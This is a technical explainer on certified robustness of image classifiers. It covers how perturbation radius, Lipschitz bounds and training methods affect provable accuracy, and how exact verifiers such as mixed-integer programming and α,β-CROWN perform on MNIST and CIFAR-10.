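# How certified robustness changes with perturbation radius, Lipschitz bound and training method

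## What it means to certify a share of inputs at a given radius

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's prediction. The field developed around image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the colour values of a picture, compute a score for each of a fixed list of classes, and predict the class with the highest score. For many of these networks, an attacker can change the prediction by altering the picture by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers repeatedly propose a defence, show that it withstands the known attacks, and then find that stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it.

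A proof of robustness covers every possible change to an input up to a stated size, including changes that no attacker has tried yet. It does not cover larger changes, and for some inputs no proof exists or nobody can find one. Certifying a classifier therefore gives the percentage of test images for which the proof succeeds at that size. This percentage depends on the size chosen, how fast the network's scores can change with its input, and the training method.

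### Local robustness and the perturbation ball

A classifier F is *locally robust* at an input x, with radius ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The inputs x′ within distance ε of x form the *perturbation ball* around x. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets every colour value in the image change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball therefore limits the combined size of the changes, which an attacker can concentrate in one pixel or spread over many. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, that for an input with only two values the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a circle.

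The definition does not require the prediction to be right. If a model misclassifies x, a certificate guarantees only that it predicts the same wrong class everywhere within the certified radius. Checking correctness requires the test set's labels.

### How large the usual radii are

Researchers usually rescale colour values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which is why many radii are written with a denominator of 255. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual ℓ∞ radii on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, which allow every value to shift by up to two or eight steps on the 0–255 scale. A two-step change is invisible, and an eight-step change looks at most like faint grain.

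The usual ℓ2 radii are 36/255 (about 0.141), 72/255 (0.282), 108/255 (0.424) and 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of radius 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps, ten by 80, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8.

| ℓ2 radius | Steps if one value changes | Steps if 100 values change equally | Steps if all 3,072 values change equally |
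|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 36 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| 72/255 | 72 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 108/255 | 108 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 255 | 25.5 | 4.6 |

What a given radius allows also depends on image size. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, usually comes at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. An ℓ2 budget of 1 spread evenly over that many values moves each by about 0.66 of a step, almost exactly what 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, which is about seven times 36/255 but allows about the same change per colour value when spread evenly.

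The radius 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose an ℓ2 ball to match the volume of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The conversion is ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, where d is the number of input values. This gives 36/255 if d counts the 1,024 pixel positions of a CIFAR-10 image, but about 62/255 if it counts all 3,072 colour values. So 36/255 is best read as a convention, and 72/255 and 108/255 are multiples of it.

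### Why radii in different norms do not compare

A proof in one norm implies a proof in the other, but usually at a radius too small to be useful. An ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so an ℓ∞ proof at 8/255 gives an ℓ2 proof at 8/255, which is less than a quarter of the smallest commonly used ℓ2 radius. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball only if the ℓ2 radius is at least √d · ε, and on CIFAR-10 √d is about 55. An ℓ2 proof at 36/255 therefore gives an ℓ∞ proof at only 0.65/255, and even an ℓ2 proof at 108/255 gives one at just under 2/255.

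Matching the volumes does not solve the problem. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, proved that when an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share goes to zero as the number of input values grows. In two dimensions the balls overlap heavily. For CIFAR-10 the formula in their proof puts the shared fraction below one part in a trillion. (Their table prints a far smaller number, 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, which the formula does not give, but the overlap is negligible either way.)

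A volume argument cannot settle how real networks behave, because adversarial examples are not random points in a ball. Araujo and colleagues therefore also trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks of radius about 0.03 and another against ℓ2 attacks of radius about 0.8. Both classified 85% of unaltered images correctly. Under ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 43% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained network kept 37%. Under ℓ2 attack, they kept 37% and 52% respectively, so which network is more robust depends on the norm.

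### Certified, true and empirical robust accuracy

*Certified accuracy* at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof of local robustness at ε. It is also called certified robust accuracy or verified robust accuracy. A misclassified input counts as a failure, however stable the wrong answer is.

*True robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly at the given radius, whether or not there is a proof. It is usually unknown, because computing it exactly takes too long for all but small networks. People can instead measure *empirical robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. A typical attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss and pulls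 it back whenever it leaves the ball.

These quantities always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since every input with a valid proof is robust but some robust inputs may lack a proof. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since every correctly classified robust input survives all attacks but some inputs may survive only because the attacks were too weak. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes these two measurable numbers as bracketing the true one. Suppose a certifier proves 40 out of 100 test images robust, and 45 others are misclassified from the start or fall to an attack. True robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 55%, with 15 images undecided. The lower bound depends on the proofs being sound, because a faulty certifier can push certified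 accuracy above true robust accuracy.

For a fixed network, true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the radius grows. The ball of radius 0.2 around an image contains the ball of radius 0.1, so any adversarial example in the smaller ball is also in the larger one, which may contain others. At radius zero the ball contains only the image, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

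A proof for a larger ball around an input also covers the smaller ones, so each correctly classified input has a *critical radius*, the largest radius at which its prediction provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a critical radius of at least ε. The *certification curve* plots this share against ε. For a single network, the curve can't rise as ε grows, but a network trained for a large radius may well certify more images at that radius than a different network certifies at a small one.

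### Three routes to a certificate

Verification, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing all lead to certificates, by quite different means.

Verification analyses a trained network over the whole ball to determine how small the correct class's lead over each rival can get. If the smallest lead is positive for every rival, the network is robust there. Given enough time, a *complete verifier* either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, typically by branch and bound, which splits the problem into easier cases. An *incomplete verifier* computes a lower bound on the smallest lead, which takes less computation, but it may return "unknown" for an input that is robust.

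A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the network's scores can change with the input. Once the bound is known, a single run of the network on an image yields a certified radius. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the image. The certificate applies to the vote and holds with high probability instead of certainty. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that Lipschitz bounds and smoothing are most effective in ℓ2. Much of the work on verification uses ℓ∞, which is one reason results from the different approaches are hard to compare.

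### Why an input goes uncertified

A correctly classified input can lack a certificate because it is not robust, meaning that the ball around it contains an adversarial example. No method can certify such an input at that radius without changing the network.

An input can also be robust while the bound is too loose to show it. An incomplete verifier might calculate that the correct class's lead could drop to −0.2 when the real minimum is +0.3. Tighter bounds fix this but take more computation. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could.

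Finally, the verifier can run out of time. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x). The difficulty comes from *unstable neurons*, ReLU units whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball. The verifier may have to check two cases for each unstable neuron, so the number of cases can double with each additional one. A larger ball tends to make more neurons unstable. Increasing the radius therefore usually makes robustness harder to prove, and it also leaves fewer robust inputs to certify.

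This makes the time limit part of the result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for verifiers in which every query consists of a network, a property to check and a timeout. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The timeouts for one benchmark may total at most six hours, which for 100 images would mean 3.6 minutes each. With a longer limit, the certified accuracy might rise for the same network at the same radius.

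The percentage alone is not enough to distinguish between these causes. Running an attack alongside the certifier helps, because each adversarial example the attack finds moves one image from "undecided" to "not robust".

### Training for robustness and training for proofs

Ideally, a training procedure would minimise the worst loss that any perturbation in the ball can cause. Computing that loss is as hard as complete verification, so practical methods approximate it with a lower or upper bound.

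*Adversarial training* runs an attack on each training image and trains on the result. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This method often gives good empirical robustness but no proof of robustness. *Certified training* trains on a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss, often from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. De Palma reports that networks trained this way are much easier to verify but lose accuracy on ordinary images.

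Brau and colleagues point out that a network may be hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A classifier can also be easy to certify without being robust. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, so certification is trivial, but the classifier is not robust if those distances are tiny.

### The margin certificate

The Lipschitz route rests on a short theorem. Write f(x) for the list of class scores at x, before any conversion to probabilities. The *Lipschitz constant* of f is the smallest number L such that

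‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

Finding this constant exactly is NP-hard, so people use a *Lipschitz bound*, a proven upper limit that may be much larger than the constant. Designers can also build a *1-Lipschitz network*, whose constant is at most 1 by construction. From here on, L is the bound in use. The *margin* at x is the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score.

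Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction.

To prove this, let c be the predicted class, j any other class and δ the perturbation. Suppose δ changes the score of c by a and the score of j by b, so that the lead of c over j changes by a − b. The whole list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖₂, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂². Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), the lead changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The lead was at least as large as the margin before the perturbation, so it stays positive if √2 · L‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the margin. This holds for every j, so c remains the prediction.

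The √2 covers the worst case, in which the top class's score falls and another class's score rises by the same amount. The factor depends on the norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general form, in which the factor is 2 for ℓ∞ when L is also measured in ℓ∞.

The certified radius can fall well short of the real distance to the nearest adversarial example. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. The bound may exceed the true Lipschitz constant, and even the true constant describes the network where it is steepest, while it may be much flatter around the image in question.

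### From margins to certified accuracy

To turn the certificate into a share of inputs, let m be the score of the *correct* class minus the highest other score. This number is negative whenever the network is wrong, so misclassified inputs drop out by themselves. The certificate covers the whole ball of radius ε exactly when m / (√2 · L) is greater than ε. For a randomly drawn test input, then,

certified accuracy at ε = probability that m > √2 · L · ε.

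The certification curve of a Lipschitz-bounded network therefore shows how its margins are distributed. The curve drops steeply where many inputs have margins close to the threshold, since a slightly larger radius leaves them uncertified, and is nearly flat where few inputs do.

Take five correctly classified inputs with margins 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.8.

| Margin | Certified radius with L = 1 | Certified radius with L = 2 |
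|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.177 |
| 0.9 | 0.636 | 0.318 |
| 1.4 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| 2.8 | 1.980 | 0.990 |

With L = 1, all five inputs are certified at radius 0.141 (36/255), and three are certified at 0.5. With L = 2 and the same margins, four are certified at 0.141 and one at 0.5. The input with margin 1.4 then has a certified radius of 0.495, slightly too small to count at 0.5.

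The threshold √2 · L · ε depends only on the product of the bound and the radius, so with the margins fixed, doubling the bound has the same effect as doubling the radius. In the example, L = 2 at radius 0.5 and L = 1 at radius 1 both require a margin above 1.414 and certify only the last input. L = 2 at radius 0.141 and L = 1 at radius 0.282 both certify four inputs.

When two people compute different Lipschitz bounds for the same trained network, its margins and its robustness are the same, but the larger bound proves less of that robustness. Two different networks also differ in their margins, so comparing their bounds L alone reveals very little. Chiron and colleagues show this by dividing all of a network's scores by a constant, which shrinks the margins and the Lipschitz bound by the same factor and leaves every certified radius unchanged. A network with L = 100 and a margin of 50 has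 the same certified radius as one with L = 1 and a margin of 0.5. Training under a tighter bound enlarges the certified radius only if the margins shrink by a smaller factor than the bound does.

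## Exact verification of small image classifiers as the radius grows

A complete verifier that finishes on a whole test set leaves no image undecided, so certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first achieved this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to be faster to verify. The networks in both experiments are tiny by current standards, but the results remain useful because they include accuracy, solve times and unstable-neuron counts side by side at several radii.

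### How a larger radius makes a neuron unstable

A ReLU neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). Take a neuron with two inputs and

z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3.

At the input (0.5, 0.4), z is 0.3. Within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, an attacker can reduce x₁ by ε and raise x₂ by ε, which lowers z by 3ε, the most possible. The opposite change raises z by 3ε.

| Radius ε | Range of z | State of the neuron |
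|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.45 | stable, output always equals z |
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.6 | just stable |
| 0.20 | −0.3 to 0.9 | unstable |

In general, a neuron in the first layer becomes unstable once ε exceeds |z| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Later layers take the outputs of earlier neurons as inputs, and the ranges of these inputs also widen as ε grows. A verifier usually computes only bounds on these ranges, so it may have to treat a neuron as unstable when tighter bounds would show that it is stable.

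Tjeng and colleagues counted the neurons they could not prove stable in three trained digit-classification networks as they increased the radius. The count rose in all three. In a network trained with a certified method at radius 0.1, the count jumped at a radius just above 0.102, so the training had apparently kept neurons stable up to its target radius and hardly any further.

### From a network to a mixed-integer program

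A mixed-integer program is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To check one image at radius ε, Tjeng and colleagues build the program as follows.

1. Each pixel of the perturbed image gets a variable, which must lie within ε of the original value and between 0 and 1.
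2. Each neuron gets a linear equation that defines its z.
3. The verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each z over the ball.
4. If l ≥ 0, the neuron's output y equals z. If u ≤ 0, y equals 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable and gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, with four inequalities: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).
5. A final condition requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one.

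A solution to this program is an adversarial example. If there is no solution, the network is robust on that image.

The variable a acts as a switch. With a = 0, the third inequality gives y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and y ≥ z then allows only inputs where z is at most 0. With a = 1, the fourth inequality gives y ≤ z, so y must equal z, and y ≥ 0 allows only inputs where z is at least 0. A stable neuron follows a single straight line over the whole ball and needs no switch. An unstable neuron's output has a bend at zero, which no single linear equation can describe, so it needs one switch. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of switch settings. (The final condition may need a few more switches to select the winning class.)

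If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the program would be much easier to solve but would describe the network only approximately. In the example neuron at radius 0.2, l is −0.3 and u is 0.9. When z is 0.3, the real output is 0.3, but the relaxed inequalities allow anything from 0.3 to 0.45. Because of this slack, the solver might return an "adversarial example" that the real network classifies correctly. Many incomplete verifiers rely on such relaxations, which is why they can fail to verify images that are robust.

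The bounds l and u greatly affect the running time, because every neuron they prove stable removes a switch. Tjeng and colleagues compute fast interval bounds first and use slower linear programming only on neurons not yet proved stable. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only those within ε of the image being verified, the mean time to solve the finished program rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds for a digit network at radius 0.1.

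### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches through the switch settings by branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, also uses branch and bound, but it replaces the general-purpose solver with bounds designed for neural networks and computes them on graphics processors.

In a small example, two hidden neurons receive the same value t, which ranges from −1 to 1 over the ball. The correct class leads its rival by 0.2 + y₁ − y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the neurons' outputs. These outputs are always equal, so the lead is always 0.2 and the image is robust.

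The verifier first computes a lower bound on the lead. It bounds y₂ from above by the line (t + 1)/2 and y₁ from below by the line αt, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Every such slope gives a valid lower bound on the lead. The bound is −0.8 when α is 0 or 1, and −0.3 when α is 0.5. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, but here even the best slope leaves the bound negative, so there is no proof yet.

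It then splits an unstable neuron, treating t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0 as separate subproblems. Both neurons output t when t ≥ 0 and 0 when t ≤ 0, and the lead is 0.2 in either case. Both subproblems now have a positive bound, so the proof is complete.

In a real network, the verifier repeats these steps many times. It discards each subproblem whose bound is positive and splits another neuron in each of the rest. It stops when no subproblems remain, when it finds an adversarial example, or when time runs out. A single positive bound can rule out adversarial examples for a vast number of switch settings.

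Splitting one neuron can also stabilise others, as it did in the example. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that looks for neurons that are unstable over the whole ball but stable within the part under analysis. *Learning to Split* (2025) reports that a learned rule for choosing which neuron to split reduced the average running time of the verifier Marabou by 6% to 56% compared with its built-in rules. α,β-CROWN also reuses work between subproblems. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a method that takes combinations of neuron states from subproblems already proved safe and adds constraints that rule them out in other subproblems.

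### What NP-completeness implies for typical images

Xiao and colleagues note that Katz and colleagues, who built the early verifier Reluplex, proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide every query in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This worst-case result does not imply that a query about a typical photograph and a typical trained network is hard, or that every query with many unstable neurons takes exponential time.

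The measured searches were usually short. One of the digit networks of Tjeng and colleagues has, on average, 121 unstable neurons per image at radius 0.1, which gives more than 10³⁶ possible on/off settings. For over 95% of the test images, the initial bounds were enough for the solver to reach an answer without trying any of these settings. The longest search covered 1,387 subproblems.

On an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, the solver needed no branching for the median image but visited more than 20,000 subproblems for each of the hardest 1% of images. A small minority of the test set can therefore largely determine the mean solve time.

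Networks can also be deliberately built to encode hard logic problems. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random logical formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. Finding a counterexample for one of these networks means finding values that make its formula true. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100, so even this type of query can be manageable at moderate sizes.

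### Exact certified accuracy on handwritten digits

Tjeng and colleagues worked mostly with MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The usual ℓ∞ radii on MNIST are 0.1 to 0.4, far above the 8/255 (about 0.03) common on CIFAR-10. Strokes and background differ so much in brightness that a digit remains recognisable after large changes, but at radius 0.5 an attacker could turn every pixel the same grey.

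The main network has two convolutional layers, one layer of 100 units, and 4,804 ReLU neurons in all. It has four versions, each trained separately with certified training at the radius tested. The verifier reached a definite answer for all 10,000 test images on each version. A full verification run took about 10 hours on eight processor cores.

| ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified by an earlier incomplete method | Certified by exact verification | Correct under attack |
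|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

Exact certified accuracy falls from 95.62% to 51.02% as the radius grows. These figures come from different networks, and part of the drop comes from training for a larger radius, which also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Among correctly classified images, the robust share falls from 97.5% to 69.1%.

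The exact figures also show the errors in the two measurements that need less computation. The incomplete method's lower bound on robustness and the attack's upper bound are within two percentage points of each other at radius 0.1, but 23 points apart at 0.4. At 0.4, the incomplete method understated robustness by 13.5 points, even though training had optimised the bound it used. The attack, projected gradient descent, overstated robustness by almost 10 points. It failed on 43% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example in the ball, compared with 11% at radius 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack was much more likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

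The results on CIFAR-10 were lower, and the verifier did not finish on every image. It certified 49.80% of images at 2/255 for a network of the same design. For a residual network with 107,496 ReLU neurons, it certified 22.40% at 8/255, and that network classified only 27.07% of unaltered images correctly. On average, only 1,906 of the residual network's neurons were unstable. The verifier ran out of time on just 0.31% of images despite the network's size, so the difficulty of verification depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total.

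The training method made a large difference to the number of unstable neurons. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, the certifiably trained network had 121 unstable neurons, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546, and verification took 136 seconds. For the adversarially trained network, the verifier proved 92.79% of images robust and found adversarial examples or misclassifications for 4.21%. The remaining 3% were undecided after 20 minutes each.

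### Adding a stability penalty to adversarial training

Tjeng and colleagues also noticed that small changes to a network could make it much easier to verify. One of their networks had many weights close to zero. Setting the smallest 80% of weights in its first layer and 25% in its second to zero raised its test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, mainly because the verifier timed out on 3% of images instead of 16%.

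Xiao and colleagues built this idea into training. They started with adversarial training and the same small convolutional architecture, then added four changes in turn. L1 regularization penalises large weights and pushes many towards zero. Weight pruning sets tiny weights to exactly zero. Neuron pruning replaces neurons that are almost always on with a linear function, and those that are almost always off with zero. The last change penalises unstable neurons. The table gives the results on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.1.

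| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Mean unstable neurons | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + L1 regularization | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + neuron pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

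The top row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour each, because verification was so slow. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each. All five networks kept about 95% accuracy under attack, but their certified accuracy ranged from 19% to 94%.

The stability penalty for one neuron is −tanh(1 + u·l), where l and u are again the bounds on z. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable and their product is positive, so the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If they have opposite signs, the product is negative, and the penalty rises towards +1 as the range extends further on both sides of zero. Training therefore pushes z to one side of zero throughout the ball around each training image.

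Xiao and colleagues then compared networks with and without the penalty at several radii, keeping the other changes in both.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Mean unstable neurons | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 s |
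| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s |

On MNIST, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.4 points. At 8/255, it nearly tripled certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy by 10 points.

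Xiao and colleagues attribute this last gain mainly to faster verification, and it does not show that the network became more robust. Without the penalty, the verifier timed out on 26% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, so true robust accuracy could have been anywhere between the certified 7.09% and the 31.28% accuracy under the attack. With the penalty, timeouts fell to 2.5% of images and true robust accuracy was between 20.27% and 22.74%, so the original network may well have been the more robust of the two.

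### Solve time at different radii

One might expect solve times to peak at middle radii. When the perturbation ball is small, few neurons are unstable and a proof should be quick. When it is very large, adversarial examples should be plentiful and easy to find. At middle radii, the nearest adversarial example may lie just inside the ball, where attacks often miss it, or just outside, where a proof needs tight bounds.

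The two early experiments do not settle whether this happens, because they timed separately trained networks rather than one fixed network at several radii. In the table, the certifiably trained networks are those of Tjeng and colleagues, and the adversarially trained networks are those Xiao and colleagues trained without the stability penalty.

| MNIST radius | Certified training: unstable neurons | Certified training: mean subproblems searched | Certified training: mean total time | Adversarial training: unstable neurons | Adversarial training: mean solve time |
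|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1.9 | 3.5 s | 278 | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 116 | 15.7 | 7.3 s | 198 | 9.4 s |
| 0.3 | 151 | 31.6 | 5.1 s | 161 | 11.8 s |
| 0.4 | 173 | 57.3 | 5.1 s | not tested | not tested |

The total times for the certifiably trained networks peak at 0.2, but they are weak evidence for the idea because they include the time spent computing the neuron bounds, which accounted for 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds at radius 0.1. The number of subproblems is a better measure of how hard the search was, and it keeps rising up to 0.4. Solve time for the adversarially trained networks also rises throughout. A peak could still appear at larger radii, or in a sweep of radii on a single network.

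In the adversarially trained networks, the number of unstable neurons falls as the radius grows. Enlarging the ball cannot reduce this number in a fixed network, so training at a larger radius evidently produced networks whose neurons stay stable over larger balls. Solve times still rose, so the number of unstable neurons alone does not determine how hard verification is. Xiao and colleagues also saw individual queries with few unstable neurons that took a long time to solve.

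The difficulty of a query may depend partly on whether the image is robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) argues that the hardest and most informative queries are images that are robust but hard to prove robust. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example, but to prove robustness it has to rule out every remaining case.

### The same function can be harder to verify

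How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its function, as well as on the function itself. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) shows this with ReluSplitter, a tool designed to replace stable neurons with groups of neurons that give the same output but include unstable ones.

In their example, a neuron outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The sum inside ranges from 3 to 7, so the neuron is stable. ReluSplitter replaces it with two neurons,

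p = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3.5) and q = max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 3.5),

and a third that outputs max(0, p − q + 4.5). Whatever the inputs, p − q equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, so the third neuron gives exactly the original output. But x₁ + x₂ − 3.5 ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, which makes both p and q unstable. The small network in the example goes from two unstable neurons to four, and from 4 possible combinations of neuron states to 16.

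The tool slowed verification of a set of fully connected MNIST networks by a factor of more than five on average. On some convolutional and residual networks, queries that had taken less than two minutes remained unsolved after 20 minutes. The altered networks have the same scores, margins, Lipschitz constant and adversarial examples as the originals, but they could have a lower certified accuracy under a fixed time limit.

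The best current verifiers can handle many such networks. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues included 120 queries on a mix of original and altered networks. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, and another verifier, PyRAT, solved 94. The published totals combine the two kinds of network, so they do not show how much the alteration slowed each tool.

### What current verifiers can handle

The early experiments needed a small network, training that kept most neurons stable, or both. Current verifiers can prove some properties of much larger networks. The 2026 competition included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries on it. The queries ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, so the results do not give a certified accuracy for the network.

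Other queries used residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers that sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of the 200 queries within a time limit of about 100 seconds each, proving robustness in 127 and finding adversarial examples in 33. The test set excluded images that a simpler bound could already certify, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

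Verifiers can also analyse components other than ReLU units. On small vision transformers at ℓ∞ radius 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 images robust, while a verifier called ACT reported all 200 as robust. Most images with known adversarial examples had already been removed from the test set, so it would be unlikely to reveal a verifier that wrongly reported robustness.

Much of what these tools can prove depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the competition, runs an attack and computes bounds similar to those of α,β-CROWN but never splits a neuron. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Time limits still matter for current models. On one certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN left 14% of test images undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

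## Critical radii across a test set and across training runs

The experiments above tested each network at radii fixed in advance. A verifier can also search for the critical radius of every image, which yields the whole certification curve of a network. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, did this for a dozen digit classifiers. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained the same network ten times with different random seeds and measured how far the certified share moved. (The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.)

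### Finding a critical radius by bisection

A complete verifier checks one radius at a time, and either proves the image robust at that radius or finds an adversarial example. A proof also holds at smaller radii and an adversarial example also counts at larger ones, so each result narrows the range that can contain the critical radius, and testing the midpoint halves it. For example, if an image's critical radius is 0.037 and the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.08, the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.04, which narrows the range to between 0 and 0.04.

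| Call | Radius tested | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | adversarial example | 0 to 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.02 | proof | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | proof | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.035 | proof | 0.035 to 0.04 |

If the search stops here, it records 0.035, the largest radius proved robust so far, as a lower bound on the critical radius. Each further call would halve the remaining uncertainty.

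If the fourth call times out, the largest radius with a proof is 0.03, and the smallest with a known adversarial example is still 0.04. Bosman and colleagues record the lower value in such cases and call the distance between the two the *verification gap*. The time-out widens this gap from 0.005 to 0.01. The recorded radius is still a valid certificate, but it understates the image's robustness by more than it would have without the time-out.

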